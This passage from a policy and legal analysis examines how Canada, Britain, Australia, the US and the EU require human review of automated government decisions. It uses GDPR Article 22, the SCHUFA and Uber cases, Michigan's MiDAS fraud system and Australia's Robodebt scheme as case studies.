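Confirming every change an agent makes can take a lot of staff time. Suppose an agent makes five changes for each of 10,000 claims a day, and an official takes ten seconds to confirm each change. The 50,000 confirmations would occupy about 23 officials for six hours, and each official would click "confirm" about 2,160 times. If four of the five changes were trivial and needed no confirmation, the same officials would have 50 seconds to review each of the remaining 10,000 changes.

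The Government of Canada tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, how they will staff it and how they will deal with "human-in-the-loop fatigue". It also warns that workload pressure can lead employees to treat an agent's rankings as decisions, and that employees may lose the skills to notice mistakes. One of its remedies is to have experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand and compare the results. For the triage tool, officers could sort 200 claims a month without seeing the predictions. This would keep them in practice and show how often experienced officers disagree with the model.

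### The same tool in Britain

*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), by Britain's former Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), has four tiers, from R1 for low risk to R4 for critical risk. Its official status is uncertain. It appears on a Cabinet Office site and lists seven of its commitments as mandatory for the whole public sector, but it is also labelled a reference release. The government had also merged CDDO into the Government Digital Service in January 2025, more than a year before the document's date.

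R3 lists "benefits triage" as an example, so the invented tool can be placed there without scoring. That tier requires formal validation, panels of subject experts, attempts to make the system fail, and a human in the loop. But R4 covers vulnerable groups and statutory functions, and an income-support agency deals with both, so a cautious official could place the tool there instead. That would add independent assurance, an external audit and quarterly recertification. The R4 list does not repeat the human in the loop, presumably because each tier includes the controls of the tiers below it.

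The model separates control over a case from control over the system. At every tier, a named person must be able to pause, disable or override the AI component.

The British model sets minimum accuracy, which Canada's questionnaire does not. A system must give correct outputs on at least 92% of test cases at R3 and 95% at R4. Accuracy may differ between protected groups by at most five percentage points at R3 and three at R4. A triage tool that only just met the R3 standard could send 800 of 10,000 claims a day to the wrong queue.

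These floors affect whether human review reduces errors. The reviewers in the first section's example, who correct 30% of wrong outputs and introduce errors into 2% of correct ones, would reduce the error rate from 8% to about 7.4% at the R3 floor but raise it from 5% to 5.4% at the R4 floor.

CDDO also addresses whether an agent is still the same after its supplier replaces the underlying model. At R3 the department pauses the affected process and tests it again, and at R4 it halts the service until the responsible senior official signs off. This is strict, and a benefits agency can do it safely only if enough officers can sort claims without the tool.

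### The same tool in Australia and the United States

Officials using the AI impact assessment tool from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency rate different kinds of harm separately, including unfair discrimination and reduced access to public services. For each, they rate the consequence from insignificant to severe and the likelihood from rare to almost certain. A grid combines the two into a low, medium or high risk rating.

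The triage tool's rating depends on whether the official considers the likelihood of harm to one claimant or across all claims. Any one claimant is unlikely to lose her home because she was put in the wrong queue, but with 10,000 claims a day, somebody almost certainly will. Losing a home is surely at least a major consequence, so considering all claims gives a high rating. This is the better approach for a government, which is responsible for all of them. A high rating leads to a full assessment and scrutiny by senior officials. The assessment covers whether staff are ready to intervene or switch the system off, but a high rating does not by itself require a person to make the final decision.

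The United States has two classes. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, calls a federal AI system high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The protected interests include access to important government services. Having an officer oversee the decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-impact class.

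Whether the prediction is a "principal basis" for a decision is debatable when the tool is used for triage. The agency could argue that the officer decides each claim on the evidence and the prediction only sets the order of work. The stronger argument is that the prediction is almost the only basis for a claim's place in the queue, and that six weeks without income is a significant effect. If the tool is high-impact, the agency must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. The agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing. The memorandum binds federal agencies, but states run much of American welfare, including unemployment insurance, so it might not cover the same tool in a state office.

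| Government | What triggers the top class | Where the triage tool falls | Human role that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | At least 76% of the possible points | Level III, or level II with more mitigation | Person makes the final decision at levels III and IV |
| United Kingdom (CDDO model) | Legal or safety consequences, vulnerable groups, statutory functions | R3, arguably R4 | Human in the loop, plus power to stop the system |
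| Australia | Serious harm that is sufficiently likely | Probably high | Staff prepare to intervene or switch it off |
| United States | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Probably high-impact | Suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable |

The European Union's AI Act adds a high-risk class of its own, which includes some systems for assessing eligibility for public benefits.

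Canada has the strictest rule about who decides, but a few points for consultation can bring the tool below the level where that rule applies. Adding safeguards is less likely to take a tool out of the American class, which depends on what the output is used for, but the American rules give the agency more freedom over what the human does. The British phrase "human in the loop" could help the woman in the slow queue more than the other three systems' rules if her agency took it to cover the sorting of claims. An agency under any of these systems could also limit the wait itself, for example by requiring an officer to open every slow-queue claim within five working days.

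## When European and British law counts a person as having decided

Canada's directive specifies when an official must make the final decision. Data protection law in the European Union and Britain instead applies special rules to important decisions in which no person took a meaningful part. A regulator or court may therefore have to determine whether the official named on a refusal actually made the decision.

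Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the restriction on fully automated decisions to a French statute of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess someone's behaviour. An EU directive widened the rule in 1995. Since May 2018 it has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

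Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a claim for income support has a legal effect. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health or reliability.

The article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, read this as a general prohibition in its 2017 guidelines. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), took the same view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. An agency can therefore break the rule even if nobody objects.

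There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency seldom has a contract with a claimant, and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse consent. Public bodies therefore rely mostly on legal authorisation. The GDPR's introductory text mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as purposes a law might authorise.

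For automated decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees at least the rights to have a person intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision, but it requires only "suitable measures" for those authorised by law. The CJEU largely closed this gap by holding that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same three rights. The law must also require the agency to use appropriate statistical methods and minimise errors.

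A solely automated decision can use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. An automated refusal of a disability benefit would therefore need a stronger legal basis than a refusal that used only payslips.

### What regulators expect of a reviewer

Article 22 does not define "solely". If an official's click were enough to make a decision no longer solely automated, any agency could avoid the rule that way. The Working Party therefore said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that the review should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has supplied.

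A reviewer can fail one of these conditions while meeting the others. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade them to change a job seeker's category lacked authority, regardless of their formal powers. An official who cannot tell what a score measures lacks competence. Suppose the woman who claimed income support has written to the agency to explain that one payslip is her partner's. A reviewer who never opens the letter has not considered all the relevant data, even if the reviewer has full power to grant the claim.

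The July 2025 guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is more detailed. It requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The authority also asks organisations about working conditions, and PrivacyWeb's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming* reports its view that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The authority had little case law to work from. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes a complaint that precedents from the European and national courts are scarce.

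### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors it used and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

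The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22. The CJEU answered that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The court checked the article's conditions in turn. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges considered the word broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that scoring was profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low, so the score significantly affected the applicant even though a bank sent the refusal.

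The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

An official who follows a risk score is in a position much like the bank's. If officers refuse nearly every claim that the system marks red, the red mark settles the outcome, and an officer's signature may not take the decision outside Article 22. The argument is weaker for a public agency that calculates its own scores, since it holds both the score and the claimant's file and could explain them together. Verfassungsblog (2023) also stresses that the ruling depends heavily on the factual finding that low scores almost always led to refusals. The same reasoning might not apply if officers overturned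 a third of red marks, though the court did not say what percentage of refusals would be enough.

This makes the override rate useful legal evidence. But a low rate may only mean that the system is accurate, so an agency that wanted to show that its officers made the decisions would also need records of what they looked at and why they agreed with the system.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU took up a further question raised by SCHUFA's trade secrecy claim. Rijo explains that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person. If it believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. An income-support claimant would probably need to be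 told that the system had counted both payslips as hers, not just that the benefits agency considers household income.

The Dutch authority published draft guidelines on such explanations in 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, organisations should always give a general account of the process without being asked, usually before the decision. The account should include the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. An application form would be a good place for it.

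### Uber's fine for deactivating drivers

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in France, where a human rights association representing more than 170 drivers complained in 2020. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam.

Uber temporarily deactivated some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and deactivated others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority, the Dutch data protection authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Their effect was significant because drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, the Dutch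 authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews. If those reviews took place only after a driver objected, they would not change how Uber made the original decision.

The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, but the decision helps only a little with the harder cases in government. The regulator found that nobody had intervened at all, so it did not have to say how much human attention would have been enough. Its treatment of temporary deactivations is more relevant, because it means that a benefits agency that automatically suspends payments while it investigates cannot safely assume that Article 22 covers only final refusals.

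### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems as well as individual decisions. Its high-risk class includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and tools that assess the risk posed by people who want to enter the EU. Some uses in policing, courts and emergency dispatch are also high-risk. Using AI to select taxpayers for audit generally is not high-risk, because the Act does not treat the administrative work of tax authorities as law enforcement.

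Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The agency using the system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

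None of this requires an official to approve every refusal. Article 14 comes closest for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a benefits tool, the duty is to make good oversight possible, so an officer who has attended a course on automation bias and has a working override button could still accept every recommendation.

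These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses described above and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, an EU claimant who believes nobody really considered her case has to rely mainly on Article 22 and national law.

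Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* described the text as still unsettled in August 2026, and in October Rijo still treated the original article as the law in force. The July amendments to the AI Act are separate from this proposal and did not change Article 22.

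### Britain's change in February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, replaced it with four new articles. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

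An organisation in Britain can now generally make significant decisions without human involvement, as long as it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted. Without explicit consent, a benefits agency using health data would need both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision.

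The Act also defines "solely" for the first time. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to demand more of reviewers, or to declare that a brief glance is enough.

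Under the looser test for the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an intelligence officer could have changed the recommendation but never looked at it. At a benefits agency, the same behaviour would not count as meaningful involvement.

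In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator's draft guidance asks for a reviewer who:

- assesses the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- can influence the outcome
- has the discretion and authority to change it
- has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- takes the relevant data and factors into account

The reviewer must do this for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the claimant's details does not count as human involvement either.

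The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, which happens after a solely automated decision when the affected person asks for a review. A well-staffed complaints team can therefore provide one of the Act's safeguards, but its review does not make the original refusal a human decision.

The draft is weaker on fixed-rule systems. The ICO would not treat the output as a decision when software applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. This makes sense for payment cards, but a benefits agency might argue the same of a program that stops payments to people whose income is above a limit. People who lost money because the limit was outdated might then not be covered by the safeguards. The final guidance should make clear that assessing someone's entitlement to a benefit is a decision, even when the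 calculation is simple.

The ICO's consultation closed in May 2026. Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported in August that the regulator had promised final guidance that summer and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, was not expected to take effect until 2027. Organisations seem to need this guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

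### An officer with 200 refusals a day

Suppose a system scores claims for income support and flags some for refusal, and one officer receives 200 flagged claims a day. If she has six hours for reviewing, she can spend 108 seconds on each. She reads the score and a short summary, and approves all 200 refusals, although she has the power to reject any of them.

Neither law sets a minimum review time. If a refusal depends on one figure in one document, 108 seconds may be enough to open the document and compare the figure with the limit. But this officer opens no documents and does not assess the relevant data, so her approval probably does not count as human involvement under the Working Party's test. The SCHUFA reasoning supports the same conclusion because every flag leads to a refusal. The ICO's draft also supports it in Britain. The ICO had already said in 2019 that decisions may effectively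 be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

In the EU, the refusals are unlawful unless an exception applies. For a public agency, that exception is usually a statute that authorises automated refusals and protects claimants. A British agency could admit that the decisions are automated and keep making them, provided that it offers the safeguards and meets the extra conditions for any health data. But if it had told claimants that an officer decided their cases, and had offered no safeguards, it would be breaking the law.

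| What the officer does | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the evidence in every case and changes wrong refusals | Human decision, outside Article 22 | Human decision, outside the new articles |
| Approves all 200 from the score and summary | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Permitted with safeguards |
| Studies 20 files and approves 180 unread | The 180 are probably solely automated | The 180 are solely automated under the ICO's draft |
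| Opens a file only after a claimant complains | Solely automated, with human intervention afterwards | Solely automated, with human intervention afterwards |

The agency could bring more of its decisions into the first row by hiring officers. Reviewing 200 refusals at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, or a day's reviewing for just over eight officers.

### Should the law require a person at all?

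In *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017), the European Banking Federation, a lobby group, argued against reading Article 22 as a prohibition. It pointed out that human decisions are often biased and that automated ones can be fairer and more accurate. Banks stood to save money from looser rules, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. If a system wrongly refuses 1% of claims and officials wrongly refuse 5%, a law that requires officials to decide harms more claimants.

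The EDPS shares some of these doubts about reviewers. It warns against adding a person to deflect accountability. It also rejects the idea that people and machines together always do better than either alone, since a badly designed combination can have the weaknesses of both. Experiments with officials give further reason to doubt reviewers.

Supporters of required human review can answer that a right to contest helps only those who use it. The Dutch authority's survey research found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land. A reviewer who checks a claim before the decision takes effect can also prevent a loss of income that an appeal could only repair later.

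To compare the two approaches over the officer's day, suppose that 20 of the 200 refusals are wrong, and that she corrects 10% of errors in a quick check but 60% in a 15-minute review. (These rates are invented, and the comparison ignores correct refusals that she wrongly overturns.) If she checks every case quickly, she corrects two errors. If the agency instead sends out all 200 refusals and 24 people ask for a review, she has 15 minutes for each. She then corrects more than two errors if at least four of the 20 wrongly refused people ask. If ten of them ask, she corrects six errors, but those six people have gone without money in the meantime and the other 14 still have a wrong refusal.

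Dropping the advance check could therefore produce fewer final errors, but only if people know about their rights, the agency answers quickly, and the system is accurate to begin with. The British safeguards set no minimum accuracy. The EU's rule sets none either, but it does require a law authorising automated decisions to make the agency minimise errors.

Both laws also give agencies an incentive to add a reviewer, even an ineffective one. The laws' special rights to an explanation and a review apply only when no person was meaningfully involved. If an agency persuades the regulator that its reviewer counts, it no longer has to give claimants those rights under these rules, even if she misses most errors, though benefits law may still give them an appeal. The EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, which would require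 the organisation to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. A simpler way to remove the incentive would be to give everyone who receives an adverse decision based on a score the same explanation and right of review, whether or not an officer approved the decision.

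## Welfare findings issued by computer: Michigan, Robodebt and South Africa's relief grant

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer decide whether unemployment benefit claimants had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could open a case, find fraud, set a penalty and start collecting the money without an official reading the file. But MiDAS had passed the file to an investigator in more than a third of the cases that the agency later re-examined. The results for cases with and without an investigator are useful evidence of what a reviewer adds in a real welfare system, though weaker evidence than they seem.

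### From a mismatched record to a seized tax refund

MiDAS was a fixed-rule system built on "logic trees", in which each fact or answer leads to a set next step. A federal judge described the process in December 2020, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and flagged any mismatch.
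2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used the post had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
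5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then had her tax refunds intercepted. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to establish. It treated a failure to reply as proof of intent, although people had ordinary reasons for not replying. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, when she had little reason to check it, and she admitted to deleting some of the agency's emails unread. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. The agency's older questionnaire had included a warning that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud, but the one MiDAS sent did not.

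The agency sometimes seized money from people who had replied on time. Grant Bauserman protested promptly when it demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency took his tax refund the following June, before it had considered the information he sent. In September it decided that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money.

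### How averaging created mismatches

Some of the mismatches came from the agency's own calculations. Employers reported wages quarterly and claimants reported them weekly. According to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency spread a quarter's income over every week in it, including weeks in which the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing.

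Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Spreading the wages over 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so the agency's record shows $500 in wages for each of the eight weeks in which she reported none. If she misses the questionnaire, the agency has a fraud case against her even though she told the truth.

The idea of averaging earnings came from CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, which had recommended it only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible account of her earnings. CSG had also proposed that an examiner review each decision the system recommended, with a manager's approval required only if the examiner disagreed. It also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. That reluctance had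 probably protected some claimants who had made honest mistakes.

### What the agency found when it looked again

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of the fraud findings reviewed by the end of 2016 were wrong. The agency itself reviewed them after federal officials raised concerns, according to a Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, and that the agency had reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, incorrectly applies the 93% to all of the system's accusations.

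*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, August 2017) reports the final count from the agency's review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency's computer system, MiDAS, had decided 40,195 of them on its own, and the agency reversed 85% of these. It reversed 44% of the other 22,589, which MiDAS had started and then referred to an investigator.

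| Cases reviewed by the agency | Number | Fraud findings not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn from appeal hearings, by September 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| Decided by computer, by December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Decided by computer, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% |

The top row comes from FOX 17 (2015), which reported that staff had confirmed fraud in only 582 of the cases. If the 22,427 cases in the second row are all among the 40,195, and their results stood, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-decided findings. That would explain the fall from 93% to 85%.

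A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. These claimants could still owe the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount. Because the agency was reviewing its own decisions, an outside reviewer might have reached different totals.

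### Why the gap does not measure the value of review

The 41-point gap between the two groups suggests that investigators prevented some wrong findings, but nothing indicates that the agency sent them cases at random. If MiDAS referred cases with better evidence of fraud, a smaller share of findings in that group would have been wrong even if the investigators had approved every case.

The count of 22,589 also leaves out cases in which investigators cleared someone, because it includes only those that ended in a fraud penalty. Suppose 100 cases are flagged, 85 of them wrongly, and investigators clear 73 of the wrong ones and uphold all 15 of the right ones. Of the 27 remaining findings, 12 are wrong, or 44%, even though the investigators corrected 86% of the errors. Investigators who corrected nothing would produce the same 44% if only 44 of every 100 cases they received were wrong.

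The share of errors that Michigan's investigators corrected could therefore have been anywhere from zero to more than four-fifths. To measure that share, the agency would have needed either to record every case it sent to investigators, including those they dropped, or to assign similar cases at random to investigators and to the computer.

The agency later withdrew more than four in ten of the fraud findings made with a person involved, which shows that investigators left many errors in place.

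### Investigators who applied the same rule

The agency's interim figures help explain why. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of the findings that involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%). In 72% of those reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had since disallowed that practice. Without those reversals, about 4,950 in all, the reversal rate in this group would have been roughly 13% of the cases reviewed.

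An investigator who accepted averaging had no reason to notice these errors. In the woman's case, he could have checked that $6,500 divided by 13 is $500, seen that she had reported no wages, and approved the finding. The judge in Cahoo's case found that staff who decided cases themselves had to follow the same logic trees as the computer. Those trees required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant did not answer the questionnaire.

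It was also hard to tell whether a person or the computer had made a decision. In the records of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an employee's username appears beside the opening of three fraud cases, but the decisions are marked "batch", meaning they were automatic. MiDAS completed the steps within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency nevertheless concluded from the file that an examiner had made the findings.

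The agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The Department of Labor wrote the next month that an automated system may not make a fraud determination, but the director disputed this. In a 2021 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan examined who had known what. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded".

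Since then, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, according to an agency statement in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). But John Philo, a lawyer for claimants at the Sugar Law Center, which was suing the agency, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". David Blanchard, another claimants' lawyer, said in Metro Times that individuals were now applying many of the same abusive standards. Both men had an interest in criticising the agency, but the figures on averaging support Blanchard's point for the cases decided before August 2015.

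A federal court settlement in February 2017 addressed the computer's decision rule as well as human review. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and to delay collection while an appeal was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan also passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

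### Compensation in Michigan

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, but some people were still waiting for their cases to be reopened. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) describes claimants who never received the original notice and took more than a year to find out what had happened. The agency was contesting their requests to reopen, which left people it had failed to reach worse off than those who had known to object.

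Bauserman and others sued for damages as well as refunds. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional right to due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. Two of the dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept a test that Michigan's Court of Appeals had often applied, and denied damages under it. The parties then settled for $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

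Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were due a share, so the average share was at most about $6,700. These people were a small fraction of the 49,910 whose cases the agency had reviewed. According to Legal News, an earlier ruling limited the class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Claimants who had lost money before then got nothing from the settlement, even if the finding against them was just as wrong.

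Cahoo's federal case was less successful. In June 2023 an appeal court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that two agency supervisors were immune from her claim. The judges did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. They granted immunity because no earlier case had clearly forbidden what happened to the remaining claimants, who had received notices and had rights of appeal before losing any money. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

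### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia made a similar averaging error on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its Department of Human Services compared people's annual earnings, as reported to the tax office, with the earnings they had declared each fortnight while on benefits. Under Australian law, these benefits are calculated fortnight by fortnight, so an annual total cannot show what a person was owed in any one fortnight.

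Take someone who earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the other 13, when he claims benefits:

| | Fortnights in work | Fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The annual total is correct, and he declared his earnings correctly, but averaging assigns him A$1,000 in every fortnight that he was out of work. Under a simplified benefit rule, he would get A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$200. He earned nothing in those fortnights, so he was entitled to the full A$600, but the system uses the averaged A$1,000 and calculates an entitlement of only A$200. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, when he owes nothing. Averaging also understates his earnings while he was working, but he claimed no benefits then, so nothing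 offsets the false debt.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. It is least reliable for people in seasonal, casual or short-term work, who are also likely to move on and off benefits. A mismatch between the annual and fortnightly figures could reasonably have prompted the department to investigate, but it was not evidence of a debt.

Before Robodebt, an officer usually investigated the mismatch and could obtain payslips from the employer. When the department automated the process, it cut out the officer's examination of the file and the routine request to the employer. Instead, it wrote to people and asked them to confirm or correct their earnings online. If they did not reply, or could not produce the details, the system averaged the annual figure and raised a debt. Some people had to find payslips from five years earlier, possibly from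 a business that had closed.

This reversed the burden of proof, as Ramos and Stojmenova Duh point out. The department should have had to show that a person owed money, but in practice the person had to show that they did not. One telephone call to an employer's payroll office might have settled the question, and the department could legally demand the records that a former employee did not have.

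Robodebt pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion, an average of about A$3,900 each. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared a debt against Deanna Amato invalid, with the government's consent, because averaged income could not establish that she owed it. In May 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts. (Some people had more than one.)

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that in 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had warned against averaging. Its 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the government has since consulted on one. The commission wanted agencies to explain their systems in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish business rules and algorithms so that independent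 experts could examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

### Would an officer have stopped Robodebt?

An officer with the payslips and the discretion to rely on them would have cancelled the A$5,200 debt in minutes. But restoring officers would not have been enough if their instructions still told them to treat averaged income as proof. The officer would have checked the tax record, divided A$26,000 by 26 and confirmed the debt. Officials had averaged income in some cases before 2015, so a human process could produce the same kind of unlawful debt, and automation mainly let the department raise such debts against far more people.

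Officers might have slowed the scheme down, because each could handle only so many files. Some would probably have noticed how many casual workers were in debt, and they could then have warned a manager, as Michigan's staff did in 2015. A warning would have helped only if the manager was willing to question the rule.

From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings in those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal, so the question did not reach a court that could have settled it publicly. The tribunal generally did not publish decisions at that level, so other people facing the same calculation had no easy way to learn that it had been rejected.

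Publishing the rule, as the Royal Commission recommended, would have given outsiders a chance to find the error. A welfare lawyer who read "divide annual income by 26" could have known, without seeing anybody's file, that it was wrong for people with irregular work.

### South Africa's bank checks

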